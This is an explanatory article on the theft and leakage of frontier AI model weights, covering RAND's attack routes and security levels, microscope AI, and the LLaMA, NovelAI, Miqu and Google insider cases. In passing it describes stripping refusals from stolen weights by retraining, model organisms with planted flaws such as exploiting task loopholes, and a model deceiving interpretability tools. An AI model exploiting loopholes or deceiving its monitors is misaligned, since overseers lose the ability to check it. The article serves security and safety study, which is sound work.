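# Theft and leakage of weights from frontier AI models kept only for study

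## What model weights are and why some models are kept only for study

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence system learns in training. A neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic, and the weights determine what that arithmetic does at each step. Engineers choose the network's layout (its architecture) and gather the data, but an automatic process sets the weights, adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs are good. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind Claude, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that a trained model contains "vast matrices of billions of numbers". He acknowledges that how those numbers produce the model's outputs is far from obvious.

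Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights and the matching software can run the model. The weights are therefore worth guarding, especially those of a frontier model, which is one at least as capable as the best models that existed when it was made. Most frontier models become products that customers use over the internet, but developers keep a few only for researchers, either because release seems too dangerous or because the models were built for study. These models bring in no revenue, but their weights can be as useful to a thief as those of any product, and someone has to decide how well to guard them, for how long, and who pays for it.

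### What a copy is worth

The American research organisation RAND (2024) estimates that the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. RAND says this size helps defenders, since a very large transfer is easier to notice and block than a small one. It helps much less against a thief inside the building than against one working through a network connection, because two terabytes fit on a portable drive.

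The file is valuable because a rival who wants to rebuild such weights from nothing needs the same computing power, training data and engineers' accumulated improvements to the method. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took an estimated thousands of GPU-years (a GPU-year is one graphics chip working for a year) and reportedly cost $78 million. Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million. GPT-4's training data was rumoured to exceed 10 terabytes.

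According to RAND, a thief who already has the file needs two more things. One is computing power to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The other is the architecture, a small amount of information that many employees know and that the thief might be able to infer from the structure of the weights. At half a cent per thousand tokens, $78 million would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output from a stolen copy. These are 2024 estimates for models that have since fallen well behind, but it remains true that training is a very expensive one-time step and each later use costs very little.

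The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. Usage logs, filters on questions and answers, and the power to close an account all depend on the developer's servers, so they do not apply to a stolen copy. The copy keeps any refusals trained into the weights, but whoever holds it can remove them with further training. The thief does not get the training data, or the staff and know-how to build the next model, so the copy becomes outdated. Until then, it provides nearly all the benefit of the original training.

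### Microscope AI

One reason to build a very capable model and then not use it is an idea called microscope AI. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, a November 2019 post by the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, describes the idea, which Olah had been talking about for some time. Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI and later helped to found Anthropic. (Interpretability research tries to work out what a model has learned by examining its internals.) He thought people worried about AI had accepted too quickly that advanced AI must take the form of agents, systems that act in the world, even though much of the danger comes from agents.

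In Olah's alternative, researchers train a model purely to predict a large body of data, then use interpretability tools to find out what it had to learn to predict so well. People use that knowledge to decide what to do, and the model itself takes no action. Olah explains the difference with Google Translate. Someone who types in a sentence and reads the translation is using a tool for its output. A microscope would instead give linguists access to all the knowledge of language implicit in the translation network, and they might never need the network to translate anything.

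A pure predictor is appealing for safety because it has no aims, so it cannot have the wrong ones. Hubinger examined this idea more sceptically in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Under the plan described there, researchers use interpretability tools to watch the network for any sign of optimisation, meaning a search for the actions that would best serve some goal, and halt if they find one. Hubinger saw two difficulties. First, it may not be possible to separate modelling from optimising. A good enough model of the world can answer the question "what is the best thing for this person to do now?", and to answer it the model probably has to run the kind of search that the researchers want to rule out. Second, even if the two can be separated in theory, the tools have to detect the optimisation before the model becomes able to deceive them.

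It is also unclear whether developers would choose to use models this way. Hubinger thought that training strong predictors would be competitive, but was much less sure about extracting what they know. A microscope cannot control a robot arm, and it doesn't help with the many small decisions for which hiring a person costs too much. It might work well where a few decisions matter a great deal, as in running a company or directing research, because the cost of involving a person is small by comparison. Olah mostly agreed that microscopes would lose to agents, and put more hope in using interpretability to audit ordinary models. He did not rule out that a group with a long lead over its rivals could keep using microscopes for quite some time.

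If microscope AI is safe, it is safe because the people who hold the model limit themselves to studying it, and nothing in the weights file makes a thief do the same. A thief can run the model for its predictions or train it further into an agent. The model is built to learn about the world, and the more it has learned, the better a starting point it is for that training.

### How far researchers can see inside

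Microscope AI already works to some extent with narrow models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes several cases. One team analysed an image network and learned previously unknown features of cell shape that predict which proteins an immune cell makes. Another extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, and taught them to top grandmasters. The grandmasters learned by solving board puzzles instead of listening to explanations, and they improved. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), a summary of a magazine article, says it was hard to judge how completely they had grasped the ideas. It also reports that Mario Krenn, who studies AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, worries that computers will soon produce solutions in physics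 that no physicist can follow.

Large language models are much harder to interpret. Anthropic's researchers found over 30 million features (roughly, concepts the network represents) in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks even a small model may have a billion or more, in which case the researchers would have found about 3% at most.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata gave a far more hopeful estimate in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and was once Olah's colleague at OpenAI, had helped persuade the field that networks represent unrelated concepts in the same neurons. He now thinks this was largely a misreading. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of the units had one main function and only 2 to 4% remained unexplained. He reports similar results in models with trillions of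 weights, but calls this a working hypothesis.

Others in the field are unconvinced. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes the claim, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim That AI Models May Be Easier* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models is understood.

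Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% measure different things, so they are closer than they look. Knowing what most neurons respond to identifies a model's parts. Using the model as a microscope requires extracting the knowledge those parts encode together, and nobody is close to doing that for frontier models. Two of the leading teams have moved away from complete understanding as their main goal. In December 2025, Smith, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they were turning from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems where they could measure progress. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down,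 so reading their written reasoning catches less.

Tools for studying models keep improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present a better method for reading out the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. Using such a method requires a running model and white-box access, meaning access to the weights and internal activity as well as the answers. The weights of a frontier model under study therefore have to be loaded and usable on machines that researchers can reach.

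### Which models stay in the laboratory

Study-only models differ a good deal in what a thief would gain from them.

The clearest case is a frontier model that its developer holds back. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that OpenAI told the evaluation group METR in 2026 that one of its research models was not intended for production, and that by then even OpenAI's own researchers could not use it. The weights of such a model may be better than anything on the market, and a thief cannot get the same thing anywhere else.

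Research variants of released models are probably far more common. Developers routinely make "helpful-only" versions, which are trained without refusals, and "model organisms", which have a deliberate flaw for colleagues to study. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team at Anthropic planted a fault in a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and several other teams had to work out what was wrong. A variant can differ very little from the product. Anthropic made "Golden Gate Claude", a version that constantly brought up the Golden Gate Bridge, by turning up a single feature. A variant of a closed commercial model therefore has nearly all the product's abilities, and anyone who steals it has in effect stolen the product, perhaps with the safeguards already off. If the variant is based on an open-weight model, which anyone may download, a thief gains little apart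 from the flaw.

Researchers also build some models in order to understand them. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, an old image-recognition network, with ordinary improvements to its architecture and no change in size or training data. This raised the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret from almost none to 99 to 100%. Sharkey and colleagues describe a longer tradition of models that are interpretable by design, mostly of small or medium size. A thief gains almost nothing from these models, and their makers often have good reason to publish them. That would change if someone built an interpretable frontier model, because it would be as capable as its peers and easier to modify.

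### Theft, leak and unauthorised access

News reports tend to run together three events that have different remedies.

Theft occurs when someone, whether an outsider or an insider, copies weights they have no right to. For example, an engineer who is allowed to use a model at work might copy its weights to a private drive. A leak occurs when someone to whom the developer gave access spreads the weights beyond their permitted holders, as happened in 2023 with LLaMA, a model that Meta had shared with researchers. Unauthorised access means using a model through its interface without permission. For example, someone could borrow a contractor's password and put questions to an unreleased model.

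The developer can end unauthorised access by changing the password, because the weights have not left its systems. After a theft or leak, nobody can recall the weights once others have copied them. Specialists use the word exfiltration for moving weights out of the systems where they are meant to stay.

Distillation blurs the line between access and theft. A person who can ask a model enough questions can train another model on its answers, and so get an imitation of the original without copying the weights file. For this reason, RAND includes distillation among the ways to steal a model. The imitation is usually worse than the original, and making it takes a great many questions, which a developer can count and limit.

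### RAND's security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and drew on a large body of writing about past break-ins. They list 38 attack vectors, or routes by which an attacker could reach the weights or get part of the way there, in nine categories. These include exploiting outdated software, tampering with a supplier's product, bribing an employee, placing a candidate in a job and, at the extreme, armed break-in and military takeover. Attackers have already used most of these routes against other targets. Money spent on closing one route does little to close the others, so a company with excellent software security is still vulnerable if its visitor policy is careless.

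The experts scored how feasible each route is for five grades of attacker. RAND used these scores to derive five security levels, each with a benchmark list of measures that includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs: hobbyist hackers, and more experienced ones making untargeted attempts | Access controls, multifactor login, basic staff training |
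| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist organisations and disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make copying hard, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
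| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Protection against insiders begins only at SL3, and RAND names insiders as one of the biggest remaining risks for a system at SL2. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5, that parts of it still needed development, and that companies would probably need help from the national security community.

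The scale is fairly reliable at the lower levels, since the experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. They disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The scores are rough averages of opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attack routes. There is also little to check their opinions against, because the most advanced attacks seldom become public. RAND warns that its assessments may well be too low.

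Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impossible. RAND proposes a restricted interface, arguing that most uses of a model do not require free access to the full weights. Interpretability research is an exception because it examines what the interface would hide, and interpretability researchers are the main users of study-only models.

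## Three leaked models: NovelAI, LLaMA and Mistral's "Miqu"

The simplest way for a developer to let researchers look inside a model is to send them the files. Meta did this in February 2023 with LLaMA, a family of language models offered only for study. A week later anyone could download the files. For comparison, in 2022 an intruder reportedly took an image model from NovelAI, a small subscription service. In 2024 an employee of one of the French company Mistral's customers posted a Mistral language model that became known as "Miqu".

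### LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, with roughly 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. It had trained the two largest on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta presented the models as a help to researchers who lacked the computing power to study such systems. It also wanted outsiders to work on known faults such as bias and invented facts. Academics, government bodies, civil society groups and industrial laboratories could apply for access, Meta would decide case by case, and the licence ruled out commercial use.

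Approved applicants received a link to download the weights onto machines that Meta did not control. Meta could then restrict their use of the weights only through the licence.

On 3 March, seven days after the announcement, someone on the anonymous message board 4chan posted a torrent of the whole LLaMA family. A torrent needs no central server because people who download the files also pass pieces of them to others, so the files stay available as long as a few of those people stay connected. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

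Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, left the most detailed account of the next few days in *llama-dl*, a page on the code-sharing site GitHub written under the name shawwn. Presser described growing impatient with the slow torrent and looking through the files that had already arrived. One of them contained the leaker's personal download link to Meta's own servers, apparently included by accident and still working. Presser published the link with a short script that downloaded all four models. They totaled 235 gigabytes, or 117 billion weights at two bytes each. A server in Chicago downloaded them in 98 minutes, compared with about six hours by torrent.

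Meta shut off the link within two hours. Presser told The Verge that ninety minutes later, a full copy was online at a storage company that charged nothing for outgoing data. Such charges had been one of the main obstacles to distributing very large models for free. More than 140,000 people saw the announcement, and Presser assumed that thousands of them downloaded the weights.

A Meta spokesperson told Vice that some people had tried to get round the approval process, but that the release strategy still balanced "responsibility and openness". Fortune (2023) reported that the company would not give up its open research practices. Meanwhile, Meta was sending takedown requests. The head of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, passed one on and warned users not to upload the LLaMA weights.

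Presser's page stayed up for another two weeks. On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice demanding the page's removal, and GitHub applied the claim to the original repository and all the copies that other users had made, 403 in total. The repositories held only a script and some notes, so removing them left the weights available. The weights were in the torrent, at the storage company and on the disks of everyone who had finished downloading, and GitHub controlled none of those.

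For the first few days, many people who tried LLaMA thought it was poor. Presser traced this to Meta's sample code, which picked words too randomly and did nothing to prevent repetition. With better settings, the largest model seemed close to GPT-3, the OpenAI model from which ChatGPT descends. The Decoder reported that LLaMA matched and sometimes beat GPT-3 on scientific benchmarks. One user ran the 65-billion-parameter model on a single graphics chip, rented for $1.50 an hour, after rounding its weights to one byte each.

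The original LLaMA could only continue a text. Presser expected someone to turn it into an assistant like ChatGPT within a year or two. Researchers at Stanford University did much of this within weeks. They took the smallest LLaMA, trained it further on instructions and answers written by another language model, and called the result Alpaca. It cost little to make and came close to one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models in ability. The researchers soon took down the public demonstration because it gave false answers and was becoming expensive to run, but anyone could still follow their method.

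Stanford was the kind of applicant Meta meant to approve, so Alpaca doesn't show what the leak itself made possible. The leak let more people do what Stanford had done. Someone with the weights and a modest budget could now make a chatbot that behaved however they liked, because Meta had already paid for the expensive pretraining.

In June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and the senior Republican of a Senate subcommittee on technology and the law, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak (US Senate, 2023). They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have known that weights handed out so freely would spread. They found no sign that it had assessed the risk beforehand. They also complained that LLaMA had been trained to refuse few requests. When asked to write a note pretending to be someone's son who needed money, ChatGPT declined but LLaMA complied.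 In this respect LLaMA was like the helpful-only models that companies now keep for internal testing, and people who downloaded it did not have to remove any safeguards.

The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them. They also asked whether Meta had considered offering an interface or a sandbox (a closed environment on its own computers) instead of sending out files. An ordinary interface would have been useless for interpretability work, but a sandbox can offer white-box access if researchers can run their own tools inside it. A sandbox might also have suited the people Meta said it wanted to help, since they were short of computing power, though Meta would have had to pay for the machines.

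Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science, VentureBeat reported. Experts told the outlet they saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI while Congress was considering regulation. Six weeks later Meta published the weights of Llama 2, the next generation, under a licence that allowed many commercial uses, which left little reason to look for copies of the first model.

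### NovelAI

NovelAI sells AI-generated stories and pictures to subscribers, so its whole business depended on its models, whereas LLaMA was a research project for Meta. NovelAI's owner, Anlatan, opened the image service on 3 October 2022. The service ran on a customised version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights were already public, and was especially good at the style of Japanese animation. Three days after the launch, an intruder reportedly broke in and stole the company's source code, which others then passed along online.

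The leak included the model as well as the code. On 30 November, eight weeks after the break-in, Anlatan (2022) complained to GitHub about a repository that linked to the leaked software and contained part of the system behind the service. The company wrote that this was the second time it had caught the same user distributing "our model and development code". It also listed 23 further copies made by other users. GitHub contacted the owners of some or all of the repositories so that they could make changes before it disabled anything.

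Anlatan's business survived the theft. Within six months it was one of a cloud company's first customers to get Nvidia's newest chips, and it went on to train better models. About two years after the break-in, it put the weights of *nai-anime-v1-full*, which NovelAI describes as its oldest anime model, online for research and personal use. This is very probably the model that had been circulating since the theft, because the image service was only three days old when the intruder struck.

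### Miqu

Around 28 January 2024 a user called "Miqu Dev" posted miqu-1-70b, a language model with 70 billion weights, on Hugging Face. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, the model equalled or beat the best model Mistral had published in most of the early tests by enthusiasts, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 beat it. People guessed that the name stood for "Mistral quantised", and some suspected Mistral of leaking the model as a stunt.

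Quantisation means storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on cheaper machines. For example, 70 billion weights fill 140 gigabytes at two bytes each and 35 gigabytes at half a byte. This makes the model's answers slightly worse and the file much easier to move. A defender who relies on detecting large transfers therefore also has to consider theft of the smaller, quantised file.

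On 31 January, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, explained where the model came from (TechBriefly, 2024). He said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had made that model in a hurry, by retraining Meta's Llama 2, to start working with a few selected customers. VentureBeat noted that Mensch did not ask for a takedown, but commented under the Hugging Face post that the poster "might consider attribution". By then, other users had converted the model back to a full-precision format, which makes further training more convenient but cannot restore the digits lost in rounding.

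Mistral could joke about the leak because the company said the model was out of date and had built it from one that was free to download.

### What a watermark can trace

A watermark here is a hidden mark in a model's weights. The developer can make one by slightly changing many weights in a secret pattern that leaves the model's answers almost unchanged, then look for that pattern in a suspect file. It can also train the model to give an odd reply to a secret phrase, then check a copy just by prompting it with the phrase. A mark shared by every copy proves only where the model came from, so to find out who leaked it, the developer has to give each recipient a copy with a different mark.

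A watermark needs only ten binary digits to distinguish 1,024 customers, and a model has billions of weights in which to hide them. Making the mark last is harder, because rounding the weights (quantisation) or training them further can erase small changes. Mistral's copy was both quantised and watermarked, so the company either added the mark after quantisation or used one that survived it. Two recipients can also learn where to look for the mark by comparing their copies for differences.

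Mensch did not explain how Mistral's watermark worked or whether it led the company to the customer. If each customer's copy had its own mark, Mistral could have identified whose copy had leaked as soon as it examined the file. The mark would not have identified the employee unless the customer kept records of who had handled the copy, and it could not have ruled out theft from the customer. It also did not stop anyone who obtained the file from running the model.

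The link in the LLaMA torrent could also have identified the leaker, although it was not designed to. Presser guessed that Meta could match it against its list of personal links, but there is no public confirmation that it did. A more careful leaker would have deleted the link, but a watermark is harder to remove because it is part of the weights that the leaker wants to share.

Neither method would have helped NovelAI. An intruder who breaks into the developer's servers, or an employee who steals the weights, takes the master copy, which carries no customer's mark. A watermark best deters people who receive a copy legitimately, know that it is marked and have a job or a contract to lose. Most of the outside researchers a developer might lend a study-only model to fit that description.

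### Why nobody could call the copies back

| | LLaMA | NovelAI | Miqu |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the weights got out | Someone posted files meant for approved researchers | An intruder reportedly broke in | A customer's employee posted them |
| Permitted holders | Approved researchers; Meta gave no public figure | The company | The company and a few early customers |
| Possible trace | A personal download link left in the torrent | None reported | A watermark |
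| Attempt at recall | Link cut within two hours of its publication, then takedown notices | Takedown notices, still going out after eight weeks | None; a request for credit |
| What the developer later published | A better model, after four and a half months | Its first anime model, after about two years | No release of this model reported at the time |

The number of holders matters because one careless or idealistic person is enough to leak the weights. If each holder independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak among n holders would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 2% for 20 holders and 63% for 1,000. These figures are only illustrative, since real holders differ and nobody knows the true rate. But somewhat better vetting helps less than one might hope when the list is long. Some of the experts RAND interviewed wanted to cut access to the low tens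 of people, and this kind of calculation supports their view.

Once the weights were out, the developers had no good options. They still had their original files, so there was nothing to give back. To undo a leak, a developer would have to get every copy deleted, including those on the private disks of people it could not identify. A takedown notice works on a website that has a legal department and wants to avoid trouble, but not on a torrent. A single surviving copy is enough to restart distribution, as Presser showed in an hour and a half.

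Acting faster would hardly have helped Meta. It closed the leaked link about as quickly as any company could be expected to on a weekend night, and by then the torrent had been public for more than a day. Larger files would slow copying a little, since a two-terabyte frontier model would take 14 hours to download at the speed Presser's server reached.

Modified copies are even harder to find. Rounding or retraining a model changes the numbers in the file, so a website that scans for exact copies will miss it. Anthropic had a similar problem with program code in the spring of 2026, when a packaging error exposed about 500,000 lines of the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). Anthropic then had more than 8,000 copies and adaptations removed from GitHub. But one programmer had already used AI to rewrite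 the code in other programming languages, and that version stayed up, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*.

No weights got out in that incident or in the intrusion that Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) covered a few weeks later, in which people used Anthropic's withheld model Claude Mythos Preview without permission.

### Feared harm and observed harm

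In 2023 many people expected the LLaMA leak to do real damage. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* described LLaMA as the most powerful model of its kind to have reached the public so far. In The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023), the cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish told people to expect large amounts of personalised spam and phishing. Blumenthal and Hawley also warned of fraud, malware, harassment and obscene material involving children.

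Three months after the leak, the senators cited two problems involving LLaMA itself. People had used it to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Alpaca had given wrong and troubling answers. Their more serious cases came from other systems, including ChatGPT, which criminals had used for malware and phishing even though it had never leaked. These examples are weak support for the fears, but three months was a short time, and the senators wrote that the full scope of abuse remained to be seen.

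The damage from image models was more concrete. Stable Diffusion, which NovelAI used as the basis for its own model, reportedly leaked on 4chan shortly before its official release in August 2022. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, users there made pornographic fakes of celebrities with it. But the developers were about to publish the weights, so the leak brought this abuse forward by days and probably added little to it.

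The same difficulty affects any attempt to measure the effects of the three leaks. A scam email does not show which model wrote it. From July 2023 a scammer could download Llama 2 legally, so even a perfect count of crimes committed with Meta's models would not isolate the effect of the leak. The evidence is consistent with a small effect or with a moderate one that nobody could detect.

Presser thought at the time that the alarm was overdone, and pointed to OpenAI's GPT-2, which people had called too dangerous to release in 2019. Four years later hardly anyone cared about it. Presser predicted that LLaMA would go the same way, and on the whole it did. But this argument compares one weak model with another, and Presser knew it would not hold forever. When asked whether random people should experiment with nuclear weapons in their basements, Presser answered, "No, but we're not there yet",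 and guessed that such models might become dangerous within the next ten years.

These three leaks are probably a poor guide to what would happen if a frontier model of 2026 leaked. All three models were close to something people could already get. NovelAI's model was based on Stable Diffusion and Miqu on Llama 2, and LLaMA was about as good as GPT-3, which OpenAI had been selling access to for years. Leaking such models makes existing abilities more convenient to use and removes supervision, but leaking a model that its developer is holding back because nothing on the market can match it would also give people new abilities.

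Presser also argued that it is hard to do evil with a language model, because it takes "talent, dedication, and time", which bad actors tend to lack. This was a fair argument when models could only continue a text. It is much weaker now that models can write and test software for hours on their own, because the user needs much less talent and no longer has to put in those hours.

Fewer people could use a leaked model that takes up terabytes than could use LLaMA. A hobbyist could run the largest LLaMA on one rented chip, but the larger model needs a whole rack of expensive machines. Companies, well-funded criminals and governments could still run it, so its size reduces the risk of spam somewhat but does little to reduce the risk of anything worse.

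Whoever posted LLaMA and Miqu wanted other people to have the files, and within days the whole field was discussing them. A spy or competitor who copied an unreleased model's weights would have every reason to keep quiet.

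## Insiders and intruders at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

The public record of espionage mostly covers people who were caught. Four cases since 2023 involve companies that build frontier models. A hacker read OpenAI's internal discussions, and a Google engineer copied plans for the company's AI supercomputers. An OpenAI engineer allegedly hid a recorder in a meeting room, and a startup's AI agents got into Anthropic's business software. No one has shown that any of them reached model weights.

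### OpenAI's internal messages, 2023

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The public learned of the breach in July 2024 from Cade Metz's New York Times article, *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too*.

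OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board about the breach that April, but not the public, because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The breach worried some employees more. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to keep its secrets from China and other adversaries. OpenAI later dismissed him over a separate leak and disputed his description of its security.

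There is no public account of how OpenAI noticed the intruder or how long the person had been reading the forum by then. The forum would have been useful to someone trying to steal weights, because engineers discuss their models' architecture at work. They also mention which models exist, and an outsider may have no other way to learn of a model that the company doesn't plan to release.

A model kept only for study has no customers, so a thief could copy its weights without touching any customer's data. By the test OpenAI applied in 2023, the theft alone would not have been a reason to tell the public.

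### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

The Ding case is much better documented because it went to trial. Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains and runs large AI models. Ding began copying confidential files to a personal account on 21 May 2022 and continued for about a year, according to *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft* (2024), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California.

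The first indictment, in March 2024, mentioned more than 500 files. The second, in February 2025, mentioned more than 1,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. By the trial, the total was over 1,200 documents and 14,000 pages, The Wire China reported. Prosecutors claimed that 105 of the documents, about 2,400 pages, contained trade secrets.

According to *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* (2026), by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, those pages described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, a network card that moves data quickly between machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer. The list does not include weights. Ding had taken part of what is needed to build a system for training models, which is very valuable to a company with money, chips and patience, but weights would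 have given that company a finished model.

#### The Chinese companies

Ding had been talking to a recruiter in China since 2020. In May 2022, the month of the first uploads, Ding had a video call with Yuan Ye, the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing startup. In June Rongshu offered Ding the job of chief technology officer, with a monthly salary, a bonus and stock. *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) puts the salary at about $14,800 a month.

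That August, Yuan asked whether Ding would tell Rongshu's engineers about Google's internal document library. Ding preferred to wait until they could meet. When Yuan asked about confidentiality, Ding answered that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, once a person had left the job. The Wire China quotes the exchange from messages shown at the trial. Ding had a point, because no company can stop an engineer from remembering things, but nobody can memorise a trillion weights, so anyone who wants them has to move a file.

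Ding left Rongshu in April 2023 and founded a company called Zhisuan, which proposed to build a platform for training large models. In November Ding presented the company to investors in Beijing, using a slide about replicating and upgrading Google's platform. Ding also sought business with state-owned companies and applied to a government programme in Shanghai that recruits experts from abroad.

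#### Nineteen months to detection

Google's security staff first became suspicious in early December 2023, more than eighteen months after the first upload, when they found 66 files that Ding had sent to a personal account. Some contained information about other employees, and the staff worried that Ding planned to leave and recruit colleagues. On 8 December an investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned Ding by video call to China, where it was one in the morning. After Ding denied looking for another job and signed a statement that any confidential files had been deleted, Fuller closed the case.

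Prosecutors said Ding downloaded the stolen files to a home computer less than two weeks before resigning on 26 December. If those dates are right, the download came after the talk with Fuller, so Ding made another copy after Google had found part of the theft and questioned him.

An outside tip about the presentation in Beijing, where Ding had advertised the technology, exposed the theft. It reached Google a few days after Ding resigned. Google suspended Ding's access within about an hour and locked the laptop the next morning. Its investigators then searched old activity logs and found the rest of the uploads. The FBI searched Ding's house on 6 January 2024, the day before Ding was booked to fly to Beijing. The search came about nineteen months after the first upload and six weeks after the presentation.

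The evidence was in Google's logs all along, but Google's monitoring records about 3 trillion data points a day on what employees do, and the software that tracks uploads and downloads records six million events a day. Ding had also copied the material into personal notes first, which removed the labels that the software looks for. Google missed a simpler clue too, because nobody compared Ding's badge scans with the location of Ding's laptop. An intern was scanning the badge at the office in California while the laptop was connecting from China. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official, told The Wire China that Google's work on insider threats had been "horrific".

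A weights file would have been harder to take this way. Even if each of the 14,000 pages took up a megabyte, which is a generous estimate, they would total 14 gigabytes, less than 1% of a two-terabyte weights file. Ding also spread his uploads over a year. Someone copying weights could split the file into pieces too, but would still have to move all two terabytes and could not disguise them as notes.

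#### Verdict and sentence

In January 2026 a jury took less than three hours to convict Ding on all fourteen counts, seven of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of such proof but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria saw no sign that Ding meant to give secrets to anyone in the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his view that Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

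On 1 September, Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervision, and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Each theft count had carried up to ten years. The fine was $2,500 according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, but $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

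It is unclear whether the theft harmed Google. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had passed the documents to anyone, and a defence expert found it very implausible that someone could rebuild Google's system from them. Investors in China had turned Rongshu down partly because the pitch lacked technical detail. Stolen know-how is harder to use than stolen weights because the buyer needs much more skilled labour to turn it into a working system.

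### The recorder at OpenAI, 2026

Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company concluded that someone had wrapped the device in toilet paper and put it there about two days earlier. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) takes these details from the Justice Department's announcement.

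Prosecutors say that security cameras had recorded an engineer near the room on several dates, although the engineer wasn't authorized to enter it. On 5 October, according to the complaint, the engineer went in and seemed to look behind the television. That day security staff opened a bag left in another room and found a similar recorder next to the engineer's wallet and identity card. The FBI arrested the engineer on 9 October. The complaint also mentions searches in a workplace tool for meeting rooms and calendars, and questions to a chatbot about building a recorder.

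The engineer is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. The engineer pleaded not guilty, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November, and no court has yet tested the allegations. Officials believe the aim was to capture sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

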